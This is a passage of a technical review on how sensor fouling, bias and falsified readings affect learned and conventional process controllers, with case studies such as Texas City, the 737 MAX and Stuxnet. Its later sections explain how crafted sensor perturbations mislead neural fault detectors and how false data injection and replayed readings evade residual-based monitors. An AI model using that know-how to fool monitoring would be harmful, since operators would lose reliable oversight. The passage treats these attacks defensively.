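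In laboratory tests with different sodium levels, the ammonium reading was off by up to 0.5 mg/L (5%) when the ammonium level was 10 mg/L, and by up to 0.4 mg/L (40%) when it was 1 mg/L. A controller with a setpoint of 1 mg/L therefore works in the range where sodium interference matters most.

Cleaning does not stop the probes from ageing. After six months, wiping removed the soft film but left a reddish-brown coating containing iron from salts that the plant adds earlier in the treatment. The membrane's protective layer also had cracks visible under a microscope. Fouling slowed the probe's response about 17-fold over 12 weeks. If the response is exponential, the time to register 63% of a change rose from about 11 seconds to 3 minutes. That is still fast compared with the daily rise and fall in ammonium, so drift is probably the larger problem for aeration control.

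Maintenance can introduce errors too. Cecconi describes a case where an incorrect adjustment against a wastewater sample made the probe's readings too high at ammonium peaks. She advises adjusting the probe this way as little as possible, and taking the sample from the same container of water that the probe is measuring, because ammonium varies across the tank.

pH probes also drift, but mainly by an offset. Schneider, Carbajal and colleagues, in *Beyond signal quality*, left four of them without maintenance for a year and found drift but no change in sensitivity. Suspended-solids probes, which measure the concentration of sludge, usually do so with light, so a film on the window can distort the reading. Samuelsson and colleagues knew of no measurements of how far these probes drift in practice. They assumed an error of 500 mg/L at a true level of 2,500 mg/L, because the laboratory samples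 used for calibration had an uncertainty of 20%.

### Why the direction of the error matters

The Henriksdal simulations covered three oxygen sensors, one ammonium sensor and one suspended solids sensor. Each could read correctly, too low or too high, with an error of 1 mg/L for oxygen and ammonium and 500 mg/L for solids. The daily variations in flow and in concentration also had three levels each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Samuelsson and colleagues simulated 57 of them, chosen so that a regression could estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors. They left out extreme cases, such as all five sensors reading too high at once.

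The simulations measured energy efficiency and the share of incoming nitrogen that the plant removed. Energy efficiency was the amount of ammonium nitrified divided by a measure of the aeration needed. Flow variation and bias in the ammonium and solids sensors reduced energy efficiency by 7% to 25% and had less effect on nitrogen removal.

The paper is inconsistent about which direction of sensor bias causes the loss. In its abstract, the cause is ammonium and solids sensors that read too low, but in its causal analysis and conclusions, the cause is sensors that read too high. The second version fits how the loops work, because when a sensor reads too high, feedback returns the reading to its setpoint and pushes the true value below it.

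| Bias | True value the controller aims for | Energy efficiency | Nitrogen removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium reads 1 mg/L high | 0 mg/L instead of 1 | About 25% lower | Lower |
| Ammonium reads 1 mg/L low | 2 mg/L instead of 1 | Higher | Lower |
| Oxygen reads 1 mg/L low | 1 mg/L above the chosen setpoint | Lower | Lower |
| Solids read 500 mg/L high | 2,000 mg/L instead of 2,500 | Lower | Lower |
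| Solids read 500 mg/L low | 3,000 mg/L instead of 2,500 | About 6% higher | About 2% higher |

An ammonium probe that reads 1 mg/L high makes the controller try to remove all the ammonium. The last traces take a lot of air to remove, so the oxygen setpoint stays at or near its maximum during peak loads. The 25% loss is larger than the saving that plants expect from ammonium control compared with a fixed oxygen setpoint. A plant with such a probe might use less energy with the ammonium controller off.

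Ammonium bias in either direction reduces nitrogen removal. When the probe reads high, the extra oxygen flows back to the unaerated tank, where it slows the conversion of nitrate into nitrogen gas. When the probe reads low, the bacteria produce less nitrate, so there is less to convert. In the regression, nitrogen removal was highest when the probe read 0.5 mg/L too low. A setpoint of 1.5 mg/L would therefore have given better nitrogen removal in this model than 1.0 mg/L.

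The benefit of a solids probe that reads low is less certain. The controller keeps more sludge in the tanks, which means more bacteria to remove ammonium. But a real plant then has to settle the sludge out of the water, and the model does not fully describe that step.

The ammonium controller can correct for a biased oxygen probe only if the setpoint it needs is within its limits. If the probe reads 1 mg/L low and the bacteria need a true 2.0 mg/L, the controller can use a setpoint of 1.0. At night, the bacteria may need only 1.0 mg/L. The correct setpoint would then be zero, but the lower limit is 1.0, so the true oxygen stays at 2.0. In the simple air-flow model used earlier, supplying the same amount of oxygen at that higher level takes about 14% more air. A probe that reads 1 mg/L high can leave the bacteria short of oxygen at peak load, because the maximum setpoint of 3.8 mg/L then gives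 them only 2.8.

The field measurements suggest that fouling makes an ammonium probe read low, which saves energy but lets more ammonium out of the plant. At the rate Cecconi measured, true ammonium would double from 1 to 2 mg/L in about nine days without cleaning, although she expects slower fouling near the outlet. The plant could break its discharge permit with no increase in its electricity bill to alert operators. Rising sodium or a bad recalibration can make the probe read high, which wastes energy.

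Samuelsson and colleagues estimate that an ammonium error of 1 mg/L lasting a year at Henriksdal would cost as much as eight full-time instrument technicians, while a biased oxygen probe would cost about as much as one technician. They do not expect any probe to be wrong all year, but the comparison strongly supports cleaning the ammonium probe first.

Biased sensors did not make each other's effects much worse, except when an ammonium probe read high and an oxygen probe in the last aerated zone read low. Surplus oxygen from that zone flows into a final unaerated zone, from which the plant pumps water back to the first tank. Larger daily variations in load did not make a biased sensor more harmful. The study left out storms and cold weather, when the plant has less spare capacity and a wrong reading could matter more.

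Engineers can reduce the damage by setting the limits according to the likely direction of drift. If fouling makes an oxygen probe read low, lowering the maximum setpoint from 2.0 to 1.5 mg/L prevents some of the excess aeration but leaves less air available for a real peak. Operators can also record how long the oxygen setpoint stays at its maximum each day, since that time will increase if an ammonium probe drifts high.

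These closed-loop results all come from simulation. The field tests at Bromma and in Orange County measured the errors of fouled probes but not how those errors affect aeration control.

Santín, Barbu and colleagues (2019), in *Dissolved Oxygen Control in Biological Wastewater Treatments with Non-Ideal Sensors and Actuators*, note that most research on oxygen control uses benchmark simulation models, which commonly assume ideal sensors. They consider noise and delay the main difficulty. Santín, Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *Improving hierarchical ammonium control operation in wastewater treatment with non-ideal sensors*, extend this work to a controller that uses ammonium to choose the oxygen setpoint. They use filters, adaptive control and a prediction of the measurement error to handle noise and delay. Fouling needs separate treatment because filters let slow drift through.

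### Signals that survive without maintenance

Even a badly drifted signal retains some information. Schneider and colleagues studied small treatment units that serve a few households and have no staff to clean probes. Their 430-litre pilot reactor treated wastewater in four-hour batches. For each batch, they wanted to know whether the bacteria had finished removing the ammonium.

The pH signal can show when the ammonium in a batch has run out, even if the probe has a constant offset. Nitrifying bacteria release acid as they consume ammonium, so the pH falls. Once the ammonium is gone, the air still drives carbon dioxide out of the water, and the pH starts to rise. This leaves a valley in the curve at the moment the ammonium runs out. If the probe reads 0.5 too high throughout the batch, the whole curve moves up, but the valley occurs at the same time.

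A program searched for this valley in 107 batches, and the researchers compared the results with laboratory measurements. For the oxygen probes, the program looked for the sudden rise that occurs when the bacteria stop using oxygen to convert ammonium. That test used only 96 batches because the oxygen probes did not yet have automatic cleaning during the first 11.

| Probe | Correct with maintenance | Correct without maintenance |
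|---|---|---|
| pH | 91 of 107 | 89 to 91 of 107 |
| Oxygen | 89 of 96 | 77 and 82 of 96 |

A year without maintenance made almost no difference to the pH result. The oxygen probes did worse despite automatic air cleaning, perhaps because nitrifying bacteria growing on the probe changed the shape of the signal. The unmaintained oxygen probes erred only on the safe side, missing some completed batches but never indicating that the ammonium was gone when it was not. The researchers tuned the program on the same batches they used to score it, so results on new batches might be slightly worse.

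The method monitors the process but does not control it. The reactor's air supply was controlled using the maintained oxygen probe, which held the oxygen level at 2.0 to 2.2 mg/L. When the researchers raised the level to 4.0 to 4.4 mg/L in a separate test, the pH valley disappeared because the stronger aeration removed carbon dioxide faster than the bacteria produced acid. A controlling probe that read 2 mg/L too low could cause the same excess aeration and hide the valley. An unmaintained pH probe is therefore a useful check only while the air supply is roughly right.

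A learned controller could use features like this valley as inputs instead of the raw pH. This would make it less sensitive to a constant offset, but the valley appears only once per batch. A continuous-flow plant has no batches, so its engineers would have to find other features or create them by briefly changing the air supply.

### Learned models at full-scale plants

The largest tests of learned models in this field use records from Avedøre, a plant near Copenhagen with a capacity equivalent to the wastewater of 350,000 people. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* presents a neural network that simulates the plant about 33 hours ahead. An engineer enters a plan for the oxygen setpoints and valves, and the model predicts ammonium, nitrate, oxygen and other quantities. The model only advises the engineer and does not control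 the plant.

About 43% of the readings in these records are missing, so the model must handle gaps. For each variable, it receives the latest value, a mask for missing readings, and the time since the last reading. This helps explain why the sensor-outage tests described earlier raised the error by less than 10%. Those outages removed roughly the last 2, 6 or 12 hours of readings, and even the longest left some older readings. The error was also averaged over the next 33 hours, and the starting readings probably matter less towards the end of that period.

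A fouled probe leaves no gap in the data, so the model treats its reading as a fresh measurement. The paper acknowledges that the model does not account for changes caused by biofilm and suggests retraining it periodically. But if engineers retrain it on readings from a drifting probe, the model will also learn the drift.

The model is also too inaccurate to reveal most fouling by itself. Its typical ammonium error is about 0.8 mg/L, almost as large as the 1 mg/L bias that increased energy use so much in the Henriksdal simulations. An engineer would have to compare many predictions with readings to distinguish such a bias from the model's error.

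The model's response to the oxygen setpoint is a more serious problem for control. In one example, raising the planned setpoint by 0.2 mg/L increased the predicted ammonium by 1.4 mg/L after about ten hours, and lowering it by the same amount reduced the prediction by 1.1 mg/L. More oxygen normally helps bacteria remove ammonium, so both changes are the opposite of what would be expected. The researchers warn that these are associations in the records rather than proven effects of aeration. One possible reason is that the plant's controller raises the oxygen setpoint when ammonium is high, so the two rise together in the records.

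This affects how the model ranks control plans. Of eight plans, it ranked the one that raised the setpoint by 0.1 mg/L last and the one that lowered it by 0.1 mg/L second. If an operator followed this ranking while a fouled ammonium probe was reading low, the model's error and the probe's error would both reduce the air supply and let more ammonium through.

In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, the same research group (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) added safety checks in a second model. They used part of the Avedøre data with 42.6% of the readings missing, records from a second Danish plant, and a detailed benchmark simulation. Their program first tests whether the recent readings and the proposed plan resemble known cases. It then simulates the plan in one piece and again in segments that start at large changes in the air supply or inflow. If one run stays within the safety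 limit and another breaks it, the program rejects the plan and shows the operator which change caused the disagreement.

For one low-oxygen plan, the single run predicted that nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, would peak at 0.043, just below the limit of 0.047. The segmented run predicted 0.055, and the benchmark simulation gave 0.060, so the program correctly rejected the plan. Overall, the check caught 93 of 187 plans that the model had wrongly approved. Splitting each plan once in the middle caught only 20.

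The check still passed half of the unsafe plans, and it is not designed to find sensor faults. Both runs start from the same readings, so a biased probe can shift them the same way without making them disagree. Simethy and colleagues also note that sensor drift can make the known cases used for calibration unrepresentative. Like the first model, this one is advisory, and the researchers tested it on recorded and simulated data.

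Cecconi used a neural network for fault detection instead. The network predicts the ammonium at the end of the tank from five other probes, and a large gap between the prediction and the reading raises an alarm. On real faults from a year of plant records, the method took a few hours to detect an incorrect calibration and one day to detect a fouling drift, much faster than most of the drift detectors described earlier. But the reading of a newly fouled probe drifting at 0.11 mg/L per day would hardly change in one day, so the detected drift was probably faster or already well advanced.

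Cecconi suggests that a controller could use the network's prediction until the faulty probe is repaired. However, one of the network's five inputs is another ammonium probe in the same tank. If both probes foul at the same time, the prediction may drift along with the reading it is supposed to check.

None of these models controls the air supply directly. Researchers also train reinforcement-learning controllers on benchmark simulations, which often assume ideal sensors, as Santín and colleagues noted in 2019. Training then includes no readings from fouled probes unless engineers add them to the simulation. The most useful missing evidence would be a record from a full-scale plant with learned aeration control that lists each probe failure, how long it lasted, and what controlled the air in the meantime.

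### Chlorine and coagulant dosing

Ammonium probes can also affect disinfection. Cecconi notes that plants can use the ammonium reading to set the chlorine dose. Chlorine and ammonium combine to form monochloramine, a long-lasting disinfectant that many drinking-water plants produce deliberately. The dose has to stay below about 5 mg of chlorine per mg of ammonium nitrogen, because chlorine above that ratio starts to break down the monochloramine.

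Suppose a plant aims for a chlorine-to-nitrogen ratio of 4.5 and the water contains 1.0 mg/L of ammonium nitrogen. If sodium makes the probe read 1.4 mg/L, the controller adds 6.3 mg/L of chlorine and the true ratio is 6.3. If fouling makes the probe read 0.6 mg/L, the controller adds only 2.7 mg/L, which produces less disinfectant and leaves ammonium in the water. The probe sits upstream of the dosing point, so feedback cannot correct the error.

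Some plants measure the chlorine left in the water after dosing and adjust the dose to hold it at a setpoint. If the flow of sample water to the analyzer stops, the chlorine in the trapped sample slowly decays and the reading falls. A controller with integral action then keeps raising the dose. A flow switch on the sample line can trigger an alarm when the flow stops.

Coagulant is a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that they settle. Plants often set the dose using an optical sensor that measures the cloudiness of the incoming water. A dirty sensor window can lead to the wrong dose, and operators may notice only when poorly treated water leaves the settling tank. A second sensor at the tank's outlet can reveal the problem, but a controller that relies on it has to wait for the water to pass through the tank.

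These dosing examples are inferred from how the loops work, not from fault experiments. Drift rates measured in wastewater do not apply directly to drinking water, which contains much less food for a biofilm. Before a plant lets a learned model set the dose, its engineers can measure how far each probe drifts between cleanings and test the model on readings with errors of that size in both directions.

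## Dependence on one sensor, redundancy and fallback

A biased probe does less harm if the plant has redundancy, meaning another way to determine the same quantity. The second value can come from a duplicate instrument or from a calculation based on other measurements, but it protects a controller only if a person or program compares the values and acts on the difference.

### Duplicate sensors and voting

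Suppose a column's true temperature is 150 °C and its two thermometers read 150.1 and 153.0 °C. The difference shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Engineers can still have the controller use the safer reading. If overheating is the main danger, that is the higher one, and the column runs about 3 °C too cool until someone finds the fault.

Adding a third thermometer, which reads 149.9 °C, lets the controller use the median, or middle reading, which the faulty thermometer affects less than the average. The median of the three readings is 150.1 °C, and the average is 151.0 °C. With integral action and a setpoint of 150 °C, a controller that uses the median brings the column to 149.9 °C, while one that uses the average brings it to 149.0 °C. If the faulty reading climbs to 180 °C, the average rises to 160 °C but the median stays at 150.1 °C.

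When all three thermometers work, the median of their readings is slightly noisier than the average. If the thermometers are equally accurate, averaging cuts random noise to 58% of a single sensor's, while taking the median cuts it to 67%.

Shutdown systems use voting in a similar way. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others.

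| Rule for shutting down | Misses a real danger | Shuts down needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With a learned controller, calculating the median outside the model and supplying only that value is safer. If the model receives all three readings, it may learn to favour one sensor, as described earlier. The training data should contain the same median.

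### Faults that affect several sensors at once

The percentages in the table assume independent failures. If a tenth of each sensor's missed dangers come from a cause that affects all three sensors, the two-out-of-three rule misses about 0.12% instead of 0.03%. Most of those misses come from the shared cause, so adding more identical sensors would hardly help.

Fouling can make redundant sensors drift together. Suppose three uncleaned ammonium probes in the same tank drift down by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 mg/L per day, close to the rate measured in Orange County. After nine days they differ by less than 0.2 mg/L, but their median is 1.0 mg/L too low. An operator who sees them agree could become more confident in a wrong value.

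Cleaning the probes on different days exposes the drift. If technicians clean one of the three probes every three days, each is cleaned every nine days, and the errors just after a cleaning are about 0, −0.33 and −0.66 mg/L. The clean probe's reading then differs visibly from the others. Separate visits also make it less likely that one bad calibration sample will throw off all three calibrations. Using probes that work on different principles helps too, provided they don't drift in the same direction.

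### Balances and other calculated checks

Analytical redundancy replaces a duplicate instrument with a calculation. For example, a soft sensor can provide the third vote alongside two thermometers, but only if it takes neither thermometer as an input.

Mass balances work similarly. Suppose a column splits a feed of 100 m³/h into a top product of 60 and a bottom product of 40. If the top meter reads 69, the products appear to exceed the feed by 9 m³/h. With a typical random error of 1 m³/h in each meter, the imbalance normally varies by about 1.7, so 9 clearly indicates a fault, but a bias of 3 m³/h could pass unnoticed.

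Data reconciliation adjusts all the readings by the smallest amounts that make the balance close, changing those from less accurate meters more. This reduces ordinary noise but spreads a large error across the other readings. With three equally accurate meters, readings of 100, 69 and 40 become 103, 66 and 37. The faulty reading is now closer to the true value, but both healthy ones are wrong by 3 m³/h. Engineers therefore need to look for large errors before they reconcile the data, especially if a learned controller uses all three values.

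The imbalance alone doesn't show which meter is wrong. A second meter on the bottom product adds another check:

| Fault | Feed minus both products | First bottom meter minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Feed meter reads high | Positive | Zero |
| Top meter reads low | Positive | Zero |
| First bottom meter reads high | Negative | Positive |
| Second bottom meter reads low | Zero | Positive |

With the extra meter, engineers can tell faults in the two bottom meters apart, but faults in the feed and top meters still produce the same pattern. Marais, Zaccaria and colleagues state the general conditions in *Detectability of Fault Signatures in a Wastewater Treatment Process*. A fault is detectable if it changes at least one check by more than the noise. It is isolable, meaning that engineers can identify it, if its pattern of positive and negative changes differs from every other fault's.

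They applied these conditions to the standard wastewater benchmark simulation, starting with 51 possible measurements. They simulated 12 faults, such as slower bacterial growth or slower settling of sludge, at eight sizes each. Of the 96 cases, 43 were detectable, and 31 of those were also isolable. Eleven measurements gave the same result as all 51. The 53 undetectable cases stayed within the noise of every sensor, so installing more of the same sensors would not have revealed them.

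These were process faults, and the sensors in the simulated control loops were ideal. A real plant with only those 11 sensors would have no spare, because removing any sensor from a minimal set makes some fault undetectable or indistinguishable from another. A faulty sensor can also look like a process fault. Marais and colleagues suggest that the outlet solids sensor alone could identify poor settling, but if it read too high, the sludge would appear to be settling badly.

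Choosing the best set of sensors is difficult because there are about 48 billion ways to pick 11 from 51. *A sensitivity-based approach to optimal sensor selection for process networks* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2022) avoids testing every combination by calculating how strongly each possible measurement responds to the plant's internal conditions, then looking for the smallest set from which a program can work out all of them. If the plant has to survive a sensor failure, engineers could remove each chosen sensor in turn and check that the rest are still sufficient.

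### The cost of extra sensors

Every added sensor needs cleaning, calibration and eventually replacement. Tran, Ngo and Das (2026), in *Cost of Sensing in Optimal Control*, include this expense in the control problem. Their controller can switch sensing off, and it incurs a penalty for each second that sensing is on. They tested it on a simplified wastewater model for 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours. The control cost below measures how far ammonium and nitrate strayed from their normal levels.

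| Charge for sensing | Time with sensors on | Control cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 36,033 s | 8,984 |
| Intermediate | 11,209 s | 9,288 |
| High | 3,364 s | 11,035 |

Raising the sensing charge from low to intermediate cut sensing time by 69% and increased the control cost by only 3%. The high charge cut sensing by 91% but increased the control cost by 23%. Continuous measurement can be wasteful when the model is accurate.

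The simulation favours sparse sensing, though, because it starts with one disturbance and adds no others, the controller knows the plant exactly, and the sensors have no faults. A probe left in the water also keeps fouling while switched off, so less sensing time doesn't necessarily mean less cleaning.

Cost is a stronger argument against duplicating every instrument than against duplicating one whose errors cost far more than its upkeep, such as the ammonium sensor in the Henriksdal simulations.

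### The Texas City explosion

In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours without removing any. The tower overflowed, and the escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded and killed 15 people. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety Board, compares the true level in the 52-metre tower with the level the operators saw:

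| Time | True level | Indicated level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 20 m | 2.6 m |
| 11:50 | 30 m | 2.6 m |
| 12:42 | 43 m | 2.4 m |
| 13:04 | 48 m | 2.4 m |

The transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom of the tower, and its reading fell from 97% to 79% of that span between 10:00 and 13:00. The control board operator trusted the reading and thought it normal for the level to drop as the tower heated up. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* says the transmitter was miscalibrated because its setting came from outdated data sheets, probably unchanged since 1975. A second transmitter set from the same sheets would probably have given the same wrong reading.

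The tower had other level instruments, but a separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years because of residue. The main transmitter's own alarm sounded at 03:09 and stayed on, but operators routinely filled the tower past that point. The day before the explosion, a supervisor had stopped the alarm checks because there was no time to finish them. Poor maintenance was thus a common cause of failure in instruments of different types.

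A mass balance would have revealed the problem. At 10:10 the readings showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was false, and probably nothing was leaving, but the two readings still implied that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The CSB found that the operators' display did not make this imbalance clear enough.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but an automatic function called MCAS used only one of them. When that angle appeared too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, on the tail, to push the nose down. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, links both fatal crashes to false readings from a single sensor. The first crash, in Indonesia in 2018, killed 189 people (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation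 of collision with terrain*), and the second, in Ethiopia five months later, killed 157 (Las Vegas Review-Journal).

In the Indonesian case, a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. According to World of Aviation's list of the investigators' findings, the missing alert also meant that maintenance staff had one less clue to the bad calibration.

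The FAA distinguishes "detected failed" data, such as the signal from a broken circuit, from "valid erroneous" data, such as the reading of a miscalibrated sensor. These correspond to loud and silent faults. In the redesigned system, MCAS keeps running on the other sensor after a detected failure. If two apparently valid readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight.

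When the two sensors differ by a smaller amount, the output is the median of their current readings and the previous output. This reduces the effect of small oscillations, but it doesn't identify a biased sensor. Suppose one sensor is exact and the other reads 3 degrees high. When the true angle rises from 2 to 6 degrees, the readings are 6 and 9, the previous output is 2, and the median is correctly 6. When the angle returns to 2, the readings are 2 and 5, the previous output is 6, and the median is 5, which is 3 degrees too high.

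The redesign also has the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other's stabilizer commands. The standby computer does this check with the same data as the active one, so the check can catch a computer failure but not a bad sensor. Two copies of a learned policy with the same inputs would have the same weakness.

In both the MCAS and Texas City accidents, a plausible but wrong value led directly to a dangerous action or to inaction, while other measurements that contradicted it went unused. The same arrangement can exist around a learned controller. However, neither accident involved one. MCAS followed fixed rules, and at Texas City an operator had closed the outlet valve by hand, so the accidents provide no evidence about how a trained model weighs a false reading.

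A controller that makes repeated moves needs a limit on their total as well as on each one. The original MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and could do so again five seconds after a pilot's correction reset it. Repeated moves added up to more than the pilots could counter with the control column alone. The redesign limits the total. Similarly, a learned policy limited to changing a valve by 2 percentage points per move can still make a 40-point error after 20 moves.

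### Testing a learned controller for hidden dependence

MCAS depended on one sensor, and engineers could see this in its design. A learned controller with dozens of inputs may depend just as heavily on one of them without any document showing it, but simulation can reveal the dependence.

1. Run the controller and the simulated plant together without faults, using typical disturbances.
2. Shift one input up and then down by the largest error found at past calibrations. Record the first change in action and the final change in the true process values.
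3. Freeze the input, then replace it with its training average. Repeat the disturbances each time.
4. Restore the input and test the next one. Then test groups that could fail together, such as probes in the same tank.

Consider a simple policy for a column's steam valve:

valve opening (%) = 50 − 36 × (*T*₁ − 150) − 4 × (*T*₂ − 150) + 2 × (*F* − 100)

*T*₁ and *T*₂ are two readings of the same temperature, and *F* is the feed flow. Each point of valve opening heats the column by 0.1 °C, which gives a loop gain of 4. The table's last column shows the error left by a disturbance that would heat the column by 1 °C without feedback. With all inputs working, that error is 0.20 °C.

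| Input | Shift | First valve move | Final temperature change | Error after the disturbance, with this input at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | +1 °C | −36 points | −0.72 °C | 0.71 °C |
| *T*₂ | +1 °C | −4 points | −0.08 °C | 0.22 °C |
| *F* | +5 m³/h | +10 points | +0.20 °C | 0.20 °C |

Losing *T*₁ more than triples the effect of the disturbance, while losing *T*₂ hardly matters, even though the two thermometers look redundant on a plant drawing. A test without disturbances would not reveal this difference, because replacing *T*₁ with its average in a steady simulation at 150 °C would change nothing. Losing the feed meter looks harmless here only because the disturbance does not involve the feed.

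Removing inputs one at a time can also miss a dependence on a pair of sensors. If a network can use either sensor, losing one has little effect, but losing both may disable it. A controller with 24 inputs has 276 pairs, few enough to test automatically. The results depend on how realistic the simulator is. Engineers need to repeat the tests after retraining because the new model may rely on different sensors.

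If a plausible fault in one input pushes the plant past a limit, engineers can add a second measurement or restrict how far that input may move the valves.

### Fallback when no trusted input remains

The bad-value rules described earlier apply to single loops. A learned controller that runs a whole unit also needs a plan for when too few trusted inputs remain.

| Fallback | Suitable when | Main weakness |
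|---|---|---|
| Hold the valves | The plant is steady and the interruption is short | Tanks can overfill, and disturbances go uncorrected |
| Hand over to PI loops | The loops have healthy sensors | A loop may use the same faulty reading |
| Move to safe setpoints | The plant has a known low-load condition | The loops still need sensors to reach it |
| Give control to the operator | The process is slow enough | The operator may see the same wrong value |
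| Shut down | The plant is close to danger | Stopping and restarting have their own risks |

Handing over to a conventional loop can worsen the effect of a sensor fault. In the example above, a bias of +1 °C in *T*₁ leaves the column 0.72 °C too cool under the learned policy, whereas a PI loop that uses *T*₁ would leave it 1.0 °C too cool. Engineers usually start a PI loop from the present valve position to avoid a jump, but if the bad reading has already moved the valve, the last position from before the fault may be safer.

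The units also have to fall back in the right order. Suppose one unit sends 50 m³/h to a tank with 20 m³ of free space, and the next unit responds to a fault by closing its inlet. The tank will fill in 24 minutes unless the first unit also cuts its flow. Operators may not react in time, so the FAA's requirement for the stabilizer is a useful standard for plants. Under that requirement, safety after any foreseeable failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

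An independent shutdown system covers the cases that the other fallbacks miss. It needs its own sensor, logic and valve, and the learned controller must not be able to override it. The Texas City tower had no automatic shutdown for high liquid level. Buncefield had one, but it failed when needed, so regular testing is as important as installation.

CISA and its partner agencies recommend several of these measures in their voluntary December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control. They say plants should be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so. Plants should also log the AI system's inputs and outputs, plan how to bypass or replace it, and limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators who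 rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

The guidance covers faulty sensors only briefly. It mentions poor data quality and suggests checking AI output against alternative sensors, including human senses, but does not address calibration, drift, stuck readings or how many independent sensors a controller needs. Its thresholds could also fail to trigger the fallback during a silent fault if the plant judges the AI system by how close the biased reading stays to its setpoint.

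## Falsified and replayed sensor values

A silent fault can also be deliberate. Someone with access to an instrument, a data link or a control computer can replace true readings with false ones that stay within every alarm limit. An attacker can change several readings together, each in the direction that affects the controller most, whereas an ordinary fault usually affects one instrument and can push the controller either way.

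Suppose a policy has 25 inputs, and a small error in any one of them moves a valve by 1 percentage point. If all 25 readings have independent random errors of that size, the effects partly cancel and the valve typically moves by √25, or 5 points. If someone chooses the direction of each error, the valve can move by 25 points, even though no single error is larger.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) compared random and deliberately misleading sensor errors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. They trained neural networks to identify 28 types of process fault from 52 sensors, then shifted every reading up or down by 0.015 standard deviations. For a thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C, that is 0.03 °C. A simple network kept its accuracy of 0.89 when the directions were random,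 but its accuracy fell to 0.60 when they were chosen to mislead it. Good accuracy under random sensor errors is therefore poor evidence that a network will withstand falsified readings.

### Falsified readings that fit the model

Many detectors check whether the readings agree with a model of the plant. Power grids use a well-studied version, which Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe with the equation

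*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* contains the meter readings, *x* the unknown state of the grid and *e* the random meter errors. The matrix *H* describes how the state determines the readings. A program finds the state *x̂* that best fits the readings and calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those predicted from *x̂*. An alarm sounds if the residual is too large.

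In the mass-balance example from the previous section, the top product meter of a distillation column read 9 m³/h too high. Closing the balance changed each of the three readings by 3 m³/h, and these changes are the residual. But if the feed meter also reads 9 m³/h too high, the readings are 109 m³/h for the feed and 69 and 40 m³/h for the products. These balance, so the residual is zero.

Liu, Ning and Reiter prove the general result. If the falsification has the form *Hc*, the estimated state moves by *c* and the residual becomes

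(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The residual is the same as before, however large *c* is, so lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help. The squared prediction error in principal component analysis has the same weakness.

In a simulation of a grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. The researchers stress that an attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is hard to obtain, and control the right meters. Two independent faults would rarely match the grid model as closely as these falsified readings do.

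*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual tests based on nonlinear models may also miss falsified readings if those readings satisfy the full power-flow equations. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tested falsified readings generated by three types of learned model on two simulated grids. The residual test flagged 1% to 5% of them, about the same as its false-alarm rate of 4.5% on normal readings.

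Learned detectors were inconsistent on the same data. One neural network scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on the conventional falsifications it had trained on, but 0.00 on all the learned ones. A possible clue, given in the paper's title, is that the falsified data contain too little noise. An alarm that triggers only when the residual is large would miss this, so engineers could also set a lower limit.

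Another defence is to protect some of the meters. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) describes earlier work on choosing which ones. In the column example, protecting any two of the three meters is enough, since two flows determine the third. Protecting only the feed meter is not enough, because the balance still closes if the top meter reads 9 too high and the bottom meter 9 too low. In general, the protected meters alone must be enough to calculate the plant's state.

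### Replayed readings at Natanz

In a replay, the control system receives old readings from normal operation while the plant does something else. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares this to intruders who record a security video and play it back during a break-in. Replayed readings keep fluctuating, so they pass a flatline test.

The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software written to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses its code and the plant's design. One version took over the controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while the pressure rose. The operators' screens and the alarm software received these normal-looking values. The plant's own control program also kept running on them,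 but its commands no longer reached the valves.

Langner tentatively believes that the software also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that separate pressure controllers kept the relief valves closed. The extent of the damage from the attack is unclear.

The replay was in an earlier version of Stuxnet, though many accounts link it to a later version, which changed the speed of the centrifuges. The later version suspended the control program, so a display of the speeds would have frozen at the last values. Because the speed is normally constant, a frozen value would have looked correct. The software could not falsify the sound of the centrifuges, and Langner thinks staff could have noticed the attack by ear because the centrifuges slowed almost to a stop and then sped up again.

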